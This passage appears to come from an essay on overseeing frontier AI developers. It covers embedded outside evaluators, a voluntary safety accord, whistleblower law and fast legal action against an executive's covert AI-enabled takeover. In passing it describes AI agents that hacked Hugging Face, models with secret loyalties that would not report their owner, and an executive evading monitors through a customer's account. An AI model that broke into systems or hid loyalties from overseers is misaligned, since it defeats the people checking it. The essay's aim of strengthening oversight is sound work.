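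Anthropic announced in October that it had given this access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. A second group, SecureBio, has much narrower access and needs approval to publish. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that OpenAI had not presented its own plan by October.

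Evaluators working among the staff might have understood the significance of the messages that OpenAI's team noticed in May. But they cannot sue, because they are neither stockholders nor directors. Their agreement with the developer should let them alert the independent directors immediately, without waiting to publish. It should also let them speak to staff in private, as METR has proposed. A chief executive who knew the limits of their access might try to hide his work by using a customer's account, so someone else would have to check those accounts.

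Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Krell's objection is serious if the aim is to review everything the company does, but six people could probably handle a narrower task, such as checking who used the strongest model each day.

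The developer also chooses its evaluators and sets their task. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore left out the warnings in May and June. An executive under suspicion would have a strong reason to set similar limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a federal law with five elements, one of which is embedded evaluators. A law could take some of these choices away from the company.

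On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

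Stockholders could ask to inspect the auditor's report, and evidence that directors knowingly ignored a warning would help to show demand futility. The same report could persuade an honest committee to sue within days.

But the accord creates no legal duty, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. The accord's controls cover what models can do and whether they break into systems on their own, so a company could satisfy them all without asking what its chief executive used the models for. The committee could close that gap by instructing the auditor to test for secret loyalties and review executives' access.

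California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on safety risks and report a catastrophic danger. It also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those the employee accuses. A quarter is three times as long as the covert takeover in the example above, so a developer would have to pass on urgent reports much faster than the law requires.

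Federal law also lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of the law. An engineer could therefore show training logs to a lawyer despite a confidentiality agreement. Many engineers may not know this, and a developer could explain it in staff training.

Forethought recommends secure reporting channels, protection against retaliation and AI systems that alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. An automatic alert would arrive sooner than a report from an employee who had to overcome doubt and fear, but a model with a secret loyalty would not send one about its owner. Developers would also need human channels, ideally straight to the independent directors' lawyer. If that lawyer already had authority to sue and a draft order, an engineer who reported an unapproved training run on Monday morning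 might have the matter before a judge by Wednesday.
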